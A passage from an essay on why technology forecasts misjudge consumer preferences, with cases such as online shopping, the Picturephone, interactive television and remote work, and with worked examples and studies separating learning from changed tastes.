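In 2000, the year the essay was about, the sceptics looked right. Online sales were about 1 percent of retail, and only 22 percent of Americans had ever bought anything online. Their main prediction, that remote shopping would flop, has since proved wrong. Online sales reached $340.2 billion in three months of 2026, though more than four-fifths of retail spending still happens offline, mostly in shops. The sceptics were most accurate about groceries, such as the grapefruit in the essay's example. In a 2022 Morning Consult survey reported by AList Daily, 82 percent of American consumers preferred to buy groceries and household goods in a shop, and 16 percent preferred to buy online.

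Their observation about what shoppers like also still held in late 2015. Pew Research Center's *Online Shopping and E-Commerce*, based on a survey of 4,787 adults at that time, found that 79 percent of Americans had bought something online, but that 64 percent would rather buy from a physical shop, all else being equal. However, 65 percent said that when they need something, they compare prices and buy wherever it is cheaper.

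The sceptics wrongly inferred that people who like shops would not buy from home. They assumed that preferences would stay fixed, and on the whole preferences did. But shoppers compare whole options, including price and time, so someone who enjoys handling goods may still give that up for a lower price or a free evening.

### Which causes fit the timing

The premise about free time stopped holding as more women took paid jobs. The share of American women with jobs or looking for them rose from about 40 percent in 1966 to about 60 percent in 2000. When TIME looked back on a 1965 forecast of more leisure, it found that Americans as a whole were working more than before computers arrived, partly because so many women had taken jobs. But most of this change came too early to explain the growth of online sales, since women's participation stopped rising at about the time online shopping began.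 Lack of time probably made many households ready to shop from home before there were many ways to do so.

Broadband fits the early growth better. Few American homes had it in 2000, but about two-thirds did by the early 2010s, when online purchases passed 5 percent of retail sales. That share has more than tripled since then, while home broadband has grown much less. Phones kept widening access. By late 2015, 51 percent of Americans had bought something with one, and a Pew Research Center survey in July 2022 found that 76 percent bought things by smartphone.

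Delivery improved over the same years, and retailers changed how they charged for it. In 2005 Amazon began offering unlimited two-day delivery for $79 a year, so members paid nothing extra to have one more parcel delivered. That removed a reason to save up purchases for a trip to town. The effect of cheaper delivery on sales is hard to isolate, because a larger volume of orders also makes delivery cheaper.

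Worry about payment mattered less than Stoll supposed. In 2008, Pew Research Center reported that 66 percent of internet users had bought a product online, although about three-quarters disliked sending personal or card details. So at least four in ten disliked it and bought anyway. Pew estimated that if the worried users had felt confident, 73 percent of internet users would have shopped online. In the same model, as quoted by Bizcommunity, persuading everyone that online shopping was convenient would have raised the share by 3 points. These estimates are based on correlations between attitudes and shopping in a survey, and they count buyers, not spending. Still, they suggest that safer payment could have added buyers, but that worry about payment was not the main obstacle to sales.

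Online reviews replaced some of the help that salespeople gave. In Pew's 2015 survey, 84 percent of Americans said that being able to ask questions was important when buying something for the first time, so Stoll was right that shoppers wanted this help. But 82 percent also consulted online ratings and reviews before such purchases, and 46 percent felt that reviews helped "a lot" to make buyers confident. About half of those who read reviews found it hard to tell whether they were honest. Reviews also helped shops, since 45 percent of Americans had used a phone inside one to read reviews or look for a better price. Stoll's example of the Camry has held up well. Car dealers still rarely sell online, and Digital Commerce 360 excludes them, along with some other businesses, for that reason.

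### Clothing

Clothing is one of the main things Americans buy online. If the wish to handle goods prevented remote buying, it should have done so for clothes, whose fit and feel are hard to judge from a picture. Shoppers still care about both. In a poll on the trade blog Wholesale Central, 66 percent of Americans named clothing as something they preferred to experience in a shop first, compared with 31 percent for beauty products. Morning Consult's respondents also preferred to buy clothes in person.

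Free returns explain much of this, and a simple calculation shows how. Suppose a jacket that fits is worth 20 dollars more to a shopper than its price, while one that does not fit, and that she cannot send back, leaves her 40 dollars worse off. A jacket she orders unseen has a 60 percent chance of fitting. On average, ordering is then worth

$$0.6 \times 20 - 0.4 \times 40 = -4 \text{ dollars.}$$

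If she can return a bad fit at no charge, with 5 dollars' worth of bother, it is worth

$$0.6 \times 20 - 0.4 \times 5 = 10 \text{ dollars.}$$

A shopper can try on jackets in a shop until one fits, but the trip takes time. Suppose the trip is worth 20 dollars to her before counting her time, which costs her 5 dollars if her afternoons are free and 15 dollars if she works full time. The trip is then worth a net 15 dollars if her afternoons are free and 5 dollars if she works full time.

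| | Afternoons free (trip worth $15) | Full-time job (trip worth $5) |
|---|---|---|
| No returns (ordering worth −$4) | Goes to the shop | Goes to the shop |
| Free returns (ordering worth $10) | Goes to the shop | Orders online |

Neither a job nor free returns alone would lead her to buy clothes online, but the two together would. Her tastes are the same in all four cases. The example also shows why nobody can neatly divide the growth of online clothing sales among its causes, since the effect of each depends on the others. If sizing information in reviews raised her chance of a good fit to 80 percent, ordering would be worth 8 dollars even without returns, which is enough for her to buy online if she has a job.

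Sceptics in 1966 said that shoppers would want to handle merchandise and be able to change their minds. The shoe retailer Zappos, which began selling online in 1999, built its business on letting customers do both at home, a possibility the sceptics had not considered. It paid for delivery in both directions, so customers could try on shoes and send back what they did not want. By 2008 its yearly gross sales had reached about $1 billion.

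Experience then makes ordering easier. Someone who has kept three shirts from one brand knows which size to order, so the next one is more likely to fit. Better information alone may explain what looks like a growing taste for buying goods unseen.

### Whether people came to like shopping online

Some people may also have come to prefer shopping online. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, 62 percent of people who bought online every week said they generally preferred it, compared with 42 percent of those who bought monthly and 18 percent of those who bought less often. Frequent use may have created the preference, or people who already disliked shops may have bought online more often. Even among the weekly buyers, 66 percent said it was important to be able to try a product in person when buying it for the first time.

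In Pew's July 2022 survey, as summarized by RetailBoss, 57 percent of Americans preferred shops and 38 percent preferred to buy online. The share preferring shops had fallen 7 points since 2015, which could reflect changed tastes, better websites or a new generation of adults. The online share of retail sales roughly doubled over the same period, so most of that growth did not require a majority of shoppers to change their preference.

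The pandemic exposed nearly everyone to remote shopping, including people who would never otherwise have tried it. If a few months of use had created a strong and lasting preference, online sales should have stayed well above their earlier trend. FRED's figures show that the online share of US retail sales rose from 6.6 percent at the end of 2014 to 11.2 percent at the end of 2019, or 0.23 points a quarter. At that rate, the share would have reached 13.5 percent in the second quarter of 2022 and about 17 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The actual shares were 14.2 and 16.9 percent, so by 2026 the share was no higher than the earlier trend predicted. Growth might have slowed without the pandemic, in which case some of the new habit did last.

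## Forecasts that expected habits to change when they did not

TIME's 1966 essay predicted that the housewife would inspect her grapefruit by video phone. The sceptics who doubted that she would shop from home are now famous for their mistake, but the forecasters who expected her to have a video phone were wrong for longer. They made the opposite mistake by assuming that people will take up a new habit because a machine makes it possible.

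### AT&T's Picturephone

AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, built a prototype video telephone in 1956 and showed the Picturephone to the public at the New York World's Fair in 1964. It soon opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington, where a three-minute call cost $16 to $27, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. In 1970 the company began installing an improved model in homes and offices in Pittsburgh, and later in Chicago. This model had a black-and-white screen about five inches across, needed three pairs of telephone wires and could not make long-distance calls. NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II* gives the price as $160 a month, plus a charge for extra minutes.

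AT&T predicted that its Picturephone would have 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980. Some accounts give its forecast for the mid-1980s as 2 million and others as 3 million. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. By July 1974 it had five, according to an AT&T account quoted by BizTech (2017), and the service had only hundreds of subscribers nationwide. The 1975 forecast was therefore more than a hundred times too high. AT&T had spent about half a billion dollars on the project, or roughly a million dollars per subscriber at the peak.

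### Explanations for the weak demand

Most commentators blame the price, people's dislike of being seen, or both, according to Carey and Elton's *When Media Are New* (2010), a history of how people took up or rejected electronic media. A buyer also had few other people to call, which made the price much worse than it looked. Suppose a subscriber pays a monthly fee $F$ and makes $N$ calls a month, and a share $s$ of the people she calls also have a set. Each video call then costs her

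$$\frac{F}{N \times s}.$$

Suppose a customer makes 100 calls a month, values seeing the other person at 2 dollars a call, and is offered a video telephone for 160 dollars a month. If 1 percent of the people she calls have sets, she can make one video call a month, which costs her 160 dollars. If they all have sets, each video call costs 1.60 dollars. She will not subscribe until 80 percent of them have sets or, if only 1 percent do, until the fee falls to 2 dollars a month. AT&T could therefore have been right that she wanted to see the people she called, even if she did not subscribe.

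A. Michael Noll, an engineer who had also done market research at AT&T, wrote in *Anatomy of a failure* (1992) that the Picturephone's failure "had little to do with either technology or cost". He argued that the picture added little to a telephone call and that some users found it a drawback. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* quotes his account of informal polls he took at lectures. Some people raised a hand when he asked who would like to see the person at the other end, but very few did when he asked who would like to be seen. Several raised a hand when he asked who would pay extra not to have video.

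Objections to being seen on the phone predated the Picturephone. During AT&T's 1927 demonstration of a television link, Lou Hoover, whose husband was then secretary of commerce, said that she sometimes "wouldn't want anyone to see how I look" on the phone. According to Big Think, an Atlanta newspaper in the Picturephone era expressed concern that people would have to be "dressed and shaved" from six in the morning until midnight. Users could turn off the camera with a button, but some feared that the other person would wonder why they had done so.

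Later products make it easier to tell the explanations apart. In 1992 AT&T launched the Videophone 2500, which sent colour pictures over one ordinary telephone line and cost $1,500. Its poor sales are weak evidence that price did not matter, because $1,500 spread over five years is $25 a month, or $25 a call for someone who can make only one video call a month. By the mid-2000s, a camera for a home computer cost $50 to $100 and most of the software was free, yet Carey and Elton judged that video calls still mattered very little for general communication. This is better evidence for Noll, although both people had to be at their computers and using the same program, and the picture was worse than the Picturephone's had been in 1970.

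Two trials tested the Picturephone with users who did not have to pay for the sets. In Phoenix, Arizona, AT&T and a federal agency used it to link the courts, probation offices, jail and public defender's office. Lawyers used the link to the jail annex heavily, but they met prisoners in person as often as before and used the Picturephone for additional conversations. The city wanted to keep running the system with its own money. In a Chicago hospital system, staff used the sets mainly as a hotline, and the sets were removed the day the government-funded trial ended. Video was valuable to lawyers who wanted to talk more often with clients in jail, but AT&T needed much broader demand.

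AT&T may also have built the wrong product for offices. Noll wrote that AT&T's early market research had found that businesses needed visual communication, but mostly for graphics. The Picturephone's designers had optimized it for faces, and it displayed text badly. By 1992 the fax machine was meeting the need for graphics. In *Failed technology management*, Van der Duin, Trott and Ortt (2024) call the general mistake of continuing to work on a problem that something else will solve first "future technology myopia".

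### Whether the forecast was wrong or early

Video calls eventually became ordinary. Phones and laptops came with cameras and the software was free, so people could try a video call without buying anything. In 2020, lockdowns moved many meetings, lessons and family visits onto video. Noll's view implied that free video calls would find few users, so he was at least partly wrong.

Kraut and Fish (1995), in *Prospects for video telephony*, made a better forecast. They replied that Noll overstated the failure, since recent field trials showed that people kept using video phones, and they predicted that the main use at home would be routine social calls. Their forecast was better because they looked at people who had the equipment, whereas Noll relied partly on audiences who were mostly imagining it. Noll also assumed that preferences would stay fixed, writing that "consumer psychology" had not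 changed since the first Picturephone and that he doubted it would.

AT&T was right that millions of people would want to make video calls, but wrong by decades about when they would make them, and wrong about the price. It also wrongly expected video to succeed the ordinary telephone. People who can now add a picture to any call at no charge still make many calls without one. That part of the forecast was a mistake about preferences, and it has remained wrong even as equipment has become cheaper.

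It is harder to tell whether people also became less bothered by being seen. The growth of video calling doesn't show this, because cost, convenience and the number of people to call all changed at the same time. Someone could repeat Noll's poll among people who make video calls every week, though that sample would under-represent those who still hate being on camera.

Carey and Elton had studied the whole history of video meetings but still misjudged what came next. In 2010 they wrote that video meetings would not be in high demand for most business purposes, however cheap and well designed the systems became. They had good evidence, including controlled experiments in which sound alone worked as well as video for many business tasks, but they did not foresee how many people would work from home.

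Wymbs and Schnaars (2004), in *On the persistence of lackluster demand*, drew six lessons from the video telephone:

1. Some new technologies never become great successes.
2. Enthusiasm in the press does not make success more certain.
3. Growth often takes longer than expected.
4. Growth often stops at a lower level than expected.
5. Separate technologies may not converge into one.
6. Innovations that depend on a complex system face more hurdles than products that work alone.

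The lessons about slow growth and low growth call for different corrections to a forecast, and forecasters cannot tell from early sales which one applies. In 2004 the video telephone looked like a case of both. It now looks mainly like a case of slow growth, partly because the telephone, camera and computer did converge. The last lesson explains much of the delay, since a video phone is useless until other people have one and a network connects them.

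### Interactive television in the 1990s

Companies had tried some form of interactive television in every decade since the 1950s, and nearly all the attempts failed. In the first half of the 1990s, cable, telephone and software companies tried again on a larger scale. Time Warner ran the best-known trial in Orlando, Florida, from late 1994 until 1997. The trials offered films on demand, games and shopping through a box attached to the television, and many included video calls.

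Evan Schwartz toured the trials for *Wired* in 1995. In the passage that Elon University reproduces, he wrote that all the companies believed they could "force a change in people's entrenched viewing habits". They expected to win revenue from other industries, such as retailing. Schwartz came home certain that he wanted to sit on the sofa and stare at his television, not use it to buy socks or a nine-pound ham.

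Schwartz also noticed that the companies visited one another's trials, attended the same conferences and bought the same market research. Their agreement about the future was therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed, because a mistake in a shared source could mislead them all.

Viewers later took up the parts of interactive television that took little effort to use. From the early 2000s they ordered films, used on-screen programme guides and voted in talent shows. Carey and Elton found that people who had such services rarely called them interactive and talked instead about control and convenience. Some viewers wanted to interact a lot, but others only wanted to choose a film and then watch it passively for two hours. Owners of digital recorders could save any programme, but mostly saved those that were already the most popular. Shopping from a screen did become common, but on computers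 and phones. The companies had correctly predicted several things people would want to do, but wrongly expected them to do these things while watching television.

Home video had already shown that viewers may not keep using a feature they paid for. In the early 1980s, VCR owners recorded about five hours of programmes a week per household. Recording later declined until only about one household in five did any, because most people used their machines to play rented and bought tapes. The DVD players that arrived in 1997 could not record, but this hardly slowed their sales. RCA's assumption that households would accept a machine that only played films had hurt its videodisc player in the 1980s, but the assumption was sound by 1997.

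In *The need for better consumer research to improve new technology forecasts*, Horst Stipp (2003) wrote that practically all the forecasts made in the 1990s about the future of television and new television technologies were wrong. He argued that the forecasters had made identifiable mistakes, which others could learn to avoid, and he called for better research on consumers.

Better research would help only if companies were willing to hear the results. Carey and Elton point out that forecasts for a new product are usually commissioned by its promoters, who use them to persuade investors and suppliers. They knew of several cases in which a sponsor had suppressed a study because its forecast was too low. Noll complained of something similar at AT&T, where he thought market researchers reported only the good news once senior managers had committed themselves. An exaggerated forecast may therefore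 reflect the sponsor's interests more than the forecaster's beliefs about what people wanted.

### Reviews of many forecasts

Single cases cannot show which mistake is more common. For *Megamistakes* (1989), Steven Schnaars surveyed forecasts from dozens of sources, including corporate studies, business magazines and Herman Kahn's *The Year 2000*. Only about 20 percent of the forecasts were accurate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts* (1989). Most of the rest were wrong by a wide margin, often because the forecaster had expected too much. The failed forecasts included artificial moons, preprogrammed dreams and robots to mow the lawn.

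Schnaars advised forecasters not to fall in love with the technology, to compare its benefits with its cost, and to ask simple questions about its customers, such as whether the product would force people to change deep-rooted customs. That question is a useful check on enthusiasm, but it would also have been a reason to doubt television, which made families rearrange their evenings. Customs are less of an obstacle when the new product is much better at something people already want.

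His 20 percent also depends on when he counted. In 1989, picture telephones and interactive television were plain failures, and remote shopping by computer was close to one. Someone repeating the count today would have to list video calls, online shopping and robot lawnmowers as forecasts that came true decades late.

In a 1992 article, "Megatrends or Megamistakes", part of which Elon University reproduces, Tom Forester listed the microwaves, video recorders, answering machines and portable phones that people had brought into their homes, but concluded that "home life remains basically the same". Demonstration "homes of the future" had mostly failed to interest consumers.

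Later evidence supports him if home life means how people divide their time. Anderson and Stoneman (2009), in *Predicting the socio-technical future (and other myths)*, compared time-use diaries from four developed countries. The weekday hours that people aged 20 to 59 spent on paid work, social activities, television and reading had changed little over about 20 years, while the internet and mobile phones spread. But habits can change a great deal while these totals stay the same, because a diary that records an hour of socializing may not show whether people spent it in a café or on the phone. Averages also hide differences between groups, and some changes take time to appear. In a British study that followed the same people, time online had no significant link with time spent socializing in the first year of internet use, but over the first two years each extra hour online was associated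 with about six fewer minutes of socializing.

Forester's conclusion also depends on the period it covers. Most American households began watching several hours of television a day in the 1950s, so a similar article written in 1960 could not have said that home life had stayed the same.

In *Failed technology futures* (2000), Frank Geels and Wim Smit studied old predictions about how information technology would affect traffic and transport. They identified seven features of these predictions that point to pitfalls and neglected questions. The pitfalls that concern users come from treating society as a fixed background. In van der Duin and colleagues' summary, forecasters often overlook or misjudge the social changes that a technology needs before people can use it. Anderson and Stoneman, drawing on Geels and Smit and a later review, add that forecasters understand social trends poorly and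 rely too much on the idea that technology determines behaviour. Geels and Smit also noticed a pitfall that concerns developers more than users, which is that bold promises tend to come early, because they help to get a technology built, and give way to more cautious assessments later.

For about two centuries, people have predicted that better communication would reduce travel, as Andrew Odlyzko notes in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*. The two have grown together, because people who communicate more also find more reasons to meet. Observers also expected railways to replace horses, but Britain's horse population kept growing until 1905 because horses were still needed to carry goods to the station. The lawyers in Phoenix likewise added video calls to their prison visits. A forecaster who assumes that a new activity will replace an old one should have some evidence that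 people regard the two as substitutes.

### Why lists of bad predictions mislead

Popular collections of failed predictions leave the opposite impression from Schnaars's because they are full of people who doubted the telephone, television or the home computer. In one favourite example, the consultants McKinsey reportedly told AT&T in the early 1980s that there would be 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The United States alone had 106 million. AT&T's forecast of a million Picturephones was at least as bad, but readers find it less amusing because few of them have ever seen a Picturephone.

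Such a list includes doubters only if the product they doubted succeeded. It leaves out Schwartz, who was right that the interactive television he saw in 1995 would not catch on. It also leaves out the many people who must have seen a Picturephone and decided they did not want one. Most doubters are probably left out, since Carey and Elton cite an estimate that more than 90 percent of new consumer products fail.

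Suppose that 100 forecasters each make a prediction about a different product, and that people take up 20 of the products.

| | People took it up | People did not | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster expected people to take it up | 15 | 45 | 60 | 75% |
| Forecaster doubted it | 5 | 35 | 40 | 12.5% |

Doubters made only 5 of the 50 wrong forecasts, or 10 percent. Suppose a writer compiles a list of ten bad predictions. She includes all 5 mistaken doubters, because everyone knows the products they dismissed. Of the 45 mistaken enthusiasts, she includes only the 5 who promised something as memorable as a flying car. Doubters make up half of her list. If she includes only products that her readers own, doubters make up all of it. A reader might conclude that doubting a new technology is usually a mistake, although 35 of the 40 doubters were right.

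Schnaars's sample is itself biased, because he drew on business magazines and corporate studies, which mostly publish forecasts of success. Carey and Elton knew of no published forecast that had predicted the failure of a new medium. His figure is therefore a fair warning about enthusiastic forecasts but is little help in estimating how often doubters are wrong. Comparing the two errors requires a sample chosen without regard to the outcome, such as every prediction that one magazine printed in a given year. A sample from TIME would include both the futurists in its essay who expected people to shop from home and the sceptics who were certain that they would not.

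## Testing whether a technology changed what people want

Television, video calls and online shopping all became common after some forecasters insisted that people would not want them. Changed preferences could explain this, but so could other causes, such as lower prices and better information. A test of whether preferences changed has to hold those other causes constant or measure them separately.

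### Dividing a rise in use among its causes

Suppose 10 percent of the households in a town own the souring machine when it costs 100 dollars. Five years later it costs 60 dollars and 30 percent own one, a rise of 20 points. When the machine was new, the firm ran two experiments in similar towns. In one, it offered some randomly chosen households the machine at 60 dollars, and 8 points more of them bought it than of the households that had to pay 100. In the other, it gave randomly chosen households an evening's demonstration and tasting, which raised purchases by 5 points. Subtracting both effects from the total leaves a remainder:

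$$20 - 8 - 5 = 7 \text{ points.}$$

The 7 points include the effects of every cause the firm did not measure. Some households may have bought a machine because their neighbours had one, their incomes rose or the new model smelled less. Some of the 7 points may also come from better information, since people learn more from five years of talking to owners than from an evening's demonstration.

Price and information can also reinforce each other, because people who don't know what a machine does will ignore a discount on it. Suppose the price cut raises purchases by 11 points among households that have seen the demonstration. Price and information together then account for 16 points, and the remainder shrinks to 4.

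Changed preferences therefore explain at most 4 points of the rise, unless the unmeasured causes reduced ownership on balance. If a recession had cut ownership by 3 points, changed preferences could explain as many as 7. The remainder is also a net figure, so it could be small because few people's tastes changed, or because some households came to like sour food while others tired of it.

Forecasters rarely have even two such experiments. Economists have instead looked for cases where a technology reached some people and not others for reasons largely unrelated to what they wanted.

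### Soap operas in Brazil

When a technology reaches different places at different times, researchers can use the places that don't have it yet to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose yearly births per 100 women fall from 14 to 10 in towns that get television, and from 13 to 10 in towns that don't. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, television accounts for the extra fall of 1 birth per 100 women in the first group.

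La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, made this kind of comparison in Brazil, where the network Rede Globo had a near-monopoly on producing the evening soap operas, or novelas, that most of the country watched. They examined 115 novelas shown between 1965 and 1999. Among the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. At 1970 birth rates, the average Brazilian woman would have had 5.8 children. Globo's signal reached 4 of the country's 3,659 areas in 1970 and 3,147 by 1991.

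*Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (Conversable Economist, 2012) quotes the final version of the study, which found that Globo's signal reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5 percent of the average. An extra 1.6 years of schooling had a similar effect. Globo's arrival could explain about 7 percent of the overall fall in Brazilian fertility.

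Globo reached richer areas first, so it may have arrived first in places where families were already shrinking. But the government awarded licences largely as political favours, and La Ferrara and colleagues found that the extra fall in births began only after the signal arrived. They also found that a rival network, which relied on imported programmes, had no significant effect on births. This suggests that the novelas mattered, and not just having a television on in the evening. Parents were paying attention to the novelas. The 20 most popular names for newborns included a main character's name in 33 percent of the areas with Globo's signal, compared with 8.5 percent of the areas without it.

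The novelas did not explicitly discuss family planning, so they probably did not work by teaching viewers about contraception. They may have changed what viewers believed about small families. In a focus group that La Ferrara and colleagues describe, women used pictures to portray the families on television as small, rich and happy, and ordinary families as larger, poor and unhappy. A viewer who concluded that people with fewer children live better could have decided to stop at two without any change in her preferences. Births fell more in the years after a novela whose heroine rose in society, which fits this explanation, but viewers may also have come to want the heroine's kind of life. The census recorded births but not attitudes, so it cannot distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in preferences.

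### Cable television in Indian villages

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) uses survey data on attitudes. The survey visited the same 2,700 households in 180 villages each year from 2001 to 2003, and 21 of the villages got cable television for the first time during that period. After cable arrived, women became less tolerant of husbands beating their wives, less likely to want their next child to be a son, and more independent in household decisions. Some of these changes were as large as the difference associated with about five years of education.

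Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of these results with the original data and code, but found serious weaknesses. Cable had no effect on women without any schooling, who made up 54 percent of the women in the survey. The measure of tolerance for beating combined six questions, and cable had no effect on the answers to three of them. Jensen and Oster reported that the most influential question was about beating a wife whose family had not given the expected jewellery or money, but interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money. Without that question, the effect was smaller and only marginally significant. Iversen and Palmer-Jones also judged the survey too weak to detect effects of this size reliably, which makes it more likely that the significant results were flukes.

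Even if the effects are real, they may not be changes in preferences. A woman who has watched city programmes may have learned which answer an interviewer will find respectable. Parents who always wanted whichever child could better support them may become less eager for a son once they learn that daughters can earn a living. The attitudes changed in the year cable arrived. New information could easily work that fast, but a taste acquired through long exposure should take longer to appear.

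### West German advertising in East Germany

Before Germany reunified in 1990, most East Germans could and did watch West German television. About a tenth of the population could not, because they lived too far from a transmitter or behind mountains. One such area, around Dresden, became known as the "valley of the clueless". In *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, Bursztyn and Cantoni used this accidental difference in reception to study the effects of advertising, which Western channels carried and East German television did not until shortly before reunification.

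The regions with and without Western television had similar employment, retail sales and savings in both 1955 and 1990. In a 1985 survey, 68 percent of young people in the Dresden district said they never watched Western channels, compared with under 2 percent in the Cottbus district. Shops in the East generally did not sell the goods advertised on Western television, so the advertisements could hardly affect purchases until reunification. After that, people in both groups of regions could buy the same goods and watch the same channels.

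Bursztyn and Cantoni compared East German households in regions that had received Western television with households in regions that had not, using spending data from 9,305 households in 1993 and 11,794 in 1998. Households in the regions with Western television did not spend significantly more in total, save less or borrow more. They may have been unable to spend more, or an effect may have faded before 1993. Still, the result is evidence against Galbraith's view that advertising makes people want to consume more overall.

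Western television did affect how households divided their spending in 1993. Households in the regions with Western television spent about 1.5 percent more on a category of goods for each extra minute of daily advertising it had received in the 1980s. They spent about 4.4 percent more on toiletries, which had received nearly three minutes a day. By 1998 the effect had shrunk to about a seventh of its earlier size and was no longer statistically significant.

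The 1993 effect also disappears when the comparison includes only places close to the limit of reception. Bursztyn and Cantoni attribute this to poor reception on both sides of the limit, which would mean comparing people who saw very little Western television with people who saw none.

Information could explain the whole pattern. Viewers learned from the advertisements about goods they could not yet buy, and everyone else learned about the goods once they were in the shops. But the disappearance of the effect does not rule out a lasting change in preferences. People around Dresden began watching Western advertisements in 1990 and may have acquired the same tastes as the earlier viewers by 1998. A comparison of two groups cannot detect a change after both have undergone it.

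### Migrants and their old brands

People who move to a new city take their past experience with them, but they face the new city's prices, shops and advertising. Suppose a brand of coffee has 60 percent of the market in one city and 20 percent in another. If past experience did not matter, people who moved from the first city to the second would buy the brand 20 percent of the time. If they buy it 36 percent of the time, past experience explains

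$$\frac{36 - 20}{60 - 20} = 40 \text{ percent}$$

of the difference between the two cities.

Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2010), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, used this idea to study purchases of packaged goods, with data on where the buyers had previously lived. They estimated that brand preferences explain 40 percent of the geographic variation in market shares. They found that the preferences lasted so long that where people had lived 50 years earlier still affected what they bought.

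Lack of information is a poor explanation for a difference that lasts decades, unless people never bother to experiment. A migrant knows that she likes her old brand and may never have tried the local one, but a jar of coffee is cheap to try. The migration study is therefore the strongest evidence of the four that experience forms lasting preferences. But it concerns brands, which are often so similar that a slight preference can decide the purchase. A preference that keeps someone loyal to a brand of coffee may be far too weak to make someone who dislikes coffee start drinking it.

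The migrants' preferences may have lasted longer than the effect of advertising in East Germany because the migrants had used their brands and could keep buying them. East Germans had mostly only seen the goods on television. Marketing studies that Bursztyn and Cantoni cite found that the effect of an advertisement lasts about six to nine months, and less if people do not buy the product in the meantime. This suggests that forecasters will learn more about what people will want later by letting them use a product than by showing it to them.

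### Remote work as a forced trial

People who are keen on a technology usually try it first, so their later enthusiasm is weak evidence of how everyone else would react. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to use the technology, as they have begun to do with AI companions. They can also study an event that forces nearly everyone to use a technology for a time and then lets them choose, as the pandemic did with remote work.

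Forecasters had long expected people to work from home by computer. In *The Third Wave* (1980), the futurist Alvin Toffler suggested that millions of jobs could move out of factories and offices into what he called the "electronic cottage". Forty years later, many households had the equipment, but Americans still did only about 5 percent of their paid work at home. Between April and December 2020 they did about half of it there, according to Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2021). A forecaster who assumed the earlier 5 percent measured what workers and employers wanted would have expected nearly everyone to go back to the office.

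In *Why working from home will stick*, Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2021) surveyed more than 30,000 Americans in several waves and predicted that people would do 20 percent of full workdays at home after the pandemic. Remote work did last, and by 2023 it made up roughly a quarter of paid workdays.

The surveys pointed to several reasons. Working from home had gone better than people expected, and workers and firms had invested in equipment and skills. Working from home also carried much less stigma than before. Some people still worried about crowds and infection, and companies had developed better technology for remote work. None of these requires a change in how much people like working at home. Someone who had always wanted to work from home, but feared her manager would think her lazy, could ask to once the stigma faded.

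Before 2020, a worker or firm could learn little about remote work by experimenting alone. A lawyer who stayed at home while her colleagues met in the office would mainly learn what it was like to be left out. Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2023) argue in *Evolution of Work From Home* that the pandemic produced information that had been hard or impossible to get, because suppliers, customers and colleagues all experimented at once. Employers and workers then reconsidered their arrangements, and those with good experiences continued to use more remote work than they had before the pandemic. In a revised version of the 2021 paper, Barrero and colleagues estimate that this forced experiment can explain over 90 percent of the lasting rise in remote work.

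That figure is an estimate of how much the experiment mattered, not of how it changed people's choices. If months at home had given workers a new taste for quiet mornings, that would also be a result of the experiment. The reports that remote work went better than expected suggest that workers learned what it was like rather than developed new tastes, but people who have come to like something may misremember how little they once expected of it. Separating learning from a change in tastes would take more specific evidence.

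| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Learning | People who had already worked from home before 2020 changed their minds least |
| Investment | Workers who received equipment and training wanted more days at home than others with equally good experiences |
| Lower stigma | Requests rose most where managers had previously disapproved of remote work |
| Changed preferences | People's wish to work at home kept growing long after the first surprises, and faded in those who went back to the office for years |

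The pandemic forced people to shop online as well as work remotely, but remote work lasted, while online sales were back on their earlier trend by 2026. Learning explains this difference better than a change in what people wanted, which should have made both habits last. Most Americans had already bought something online before the pandemic and had little left to learn, whereas few firms had ever tried sending nearly all their office staff home. The comparison is only suggestive, since remote work also needed employers' permission.

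### People who change and generations that replace them

Public opinion can change even if nobody changes their mind, because older people die and younger ones reach adulthood. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, and over ten years 150 of them die and 150 young people take their place. Eighty percent of those who die preferred shops to buying online, compared with 30 percent of the newcomers. Among the 850 people who are there throughout, the figure is 60 percent at the start and the end.

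| | Prefer shops at the start | Prefer shops ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| 850 adults present throughout | 510 | 510 |
| 150 who die, then 150 newcomers | 120 | 45 |
| All 1,000 adults | 630 (63%) | 555 (55.5%) |

The share who prefer shops falls by 7.5 points although not one person has changed. In general, if a fraction $r$ of the population is replaced, the overall change is

$$(1 - r) \times (\text{change among those who stay}) + r \times (\text{newcomers} - \text{those who left}).$$

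In the example, the first term is zero and the second is $0.15 \times (30 - 80) = -7.5$ points. Pew Research Center's figures fell by about as much between 2015 and 2022, but two separate surveys are not enough to determine how much of the drop came from people who changed their minds.

Following the same people over time can separate the two terms. The Indian survey did this, but the East German surveys covered different households in 1993 and 1998. In studies that follow the same people, some drop out, and those who remain grow older, which can change their preferences whether or not they use the technology. A comparison group without the technology helps account for the effect of aging.

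A generational change may still be an effect of the technology, since young adults who grew up with online shopping may have formed their preferences by using it. Or, as Stigler and Becker argued, the young may only have less invested in the old ways. Demand can shift within months or years of adults getting a technology if using it changes what they want, but the full shift takes decades if it mainly affects people who grow up with it.

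### When the cause can stay undecided

Forecasters can often use these studies' results without knowing whether people learned something or came to want something new. For example, someone predicting births in a Brazilian town about to receive Globo could have lowered the forecast by 0.5 percentage points a year, based on what happened in towns that already had it.

The cause does matter when a forecast has to carry over to another product, such as a rival network. It also matters when the forecaster has to predict something else that the study did not observe:

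- **How fast demand will grow.** A good demonstration can spread information in a week, but a taste that comes from months of use cannot develop faster than people use the product.
- **Where growth will stop.** Learning stops raising demand once people know what the product does for them. A taste that strengthens with use may go on raising it for longer.
- **What happens if people lose access.** Someone who has learned that she works well at home will probably still know it after two years in an office, while a habit may have faded.

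## Asking people about products they have not used

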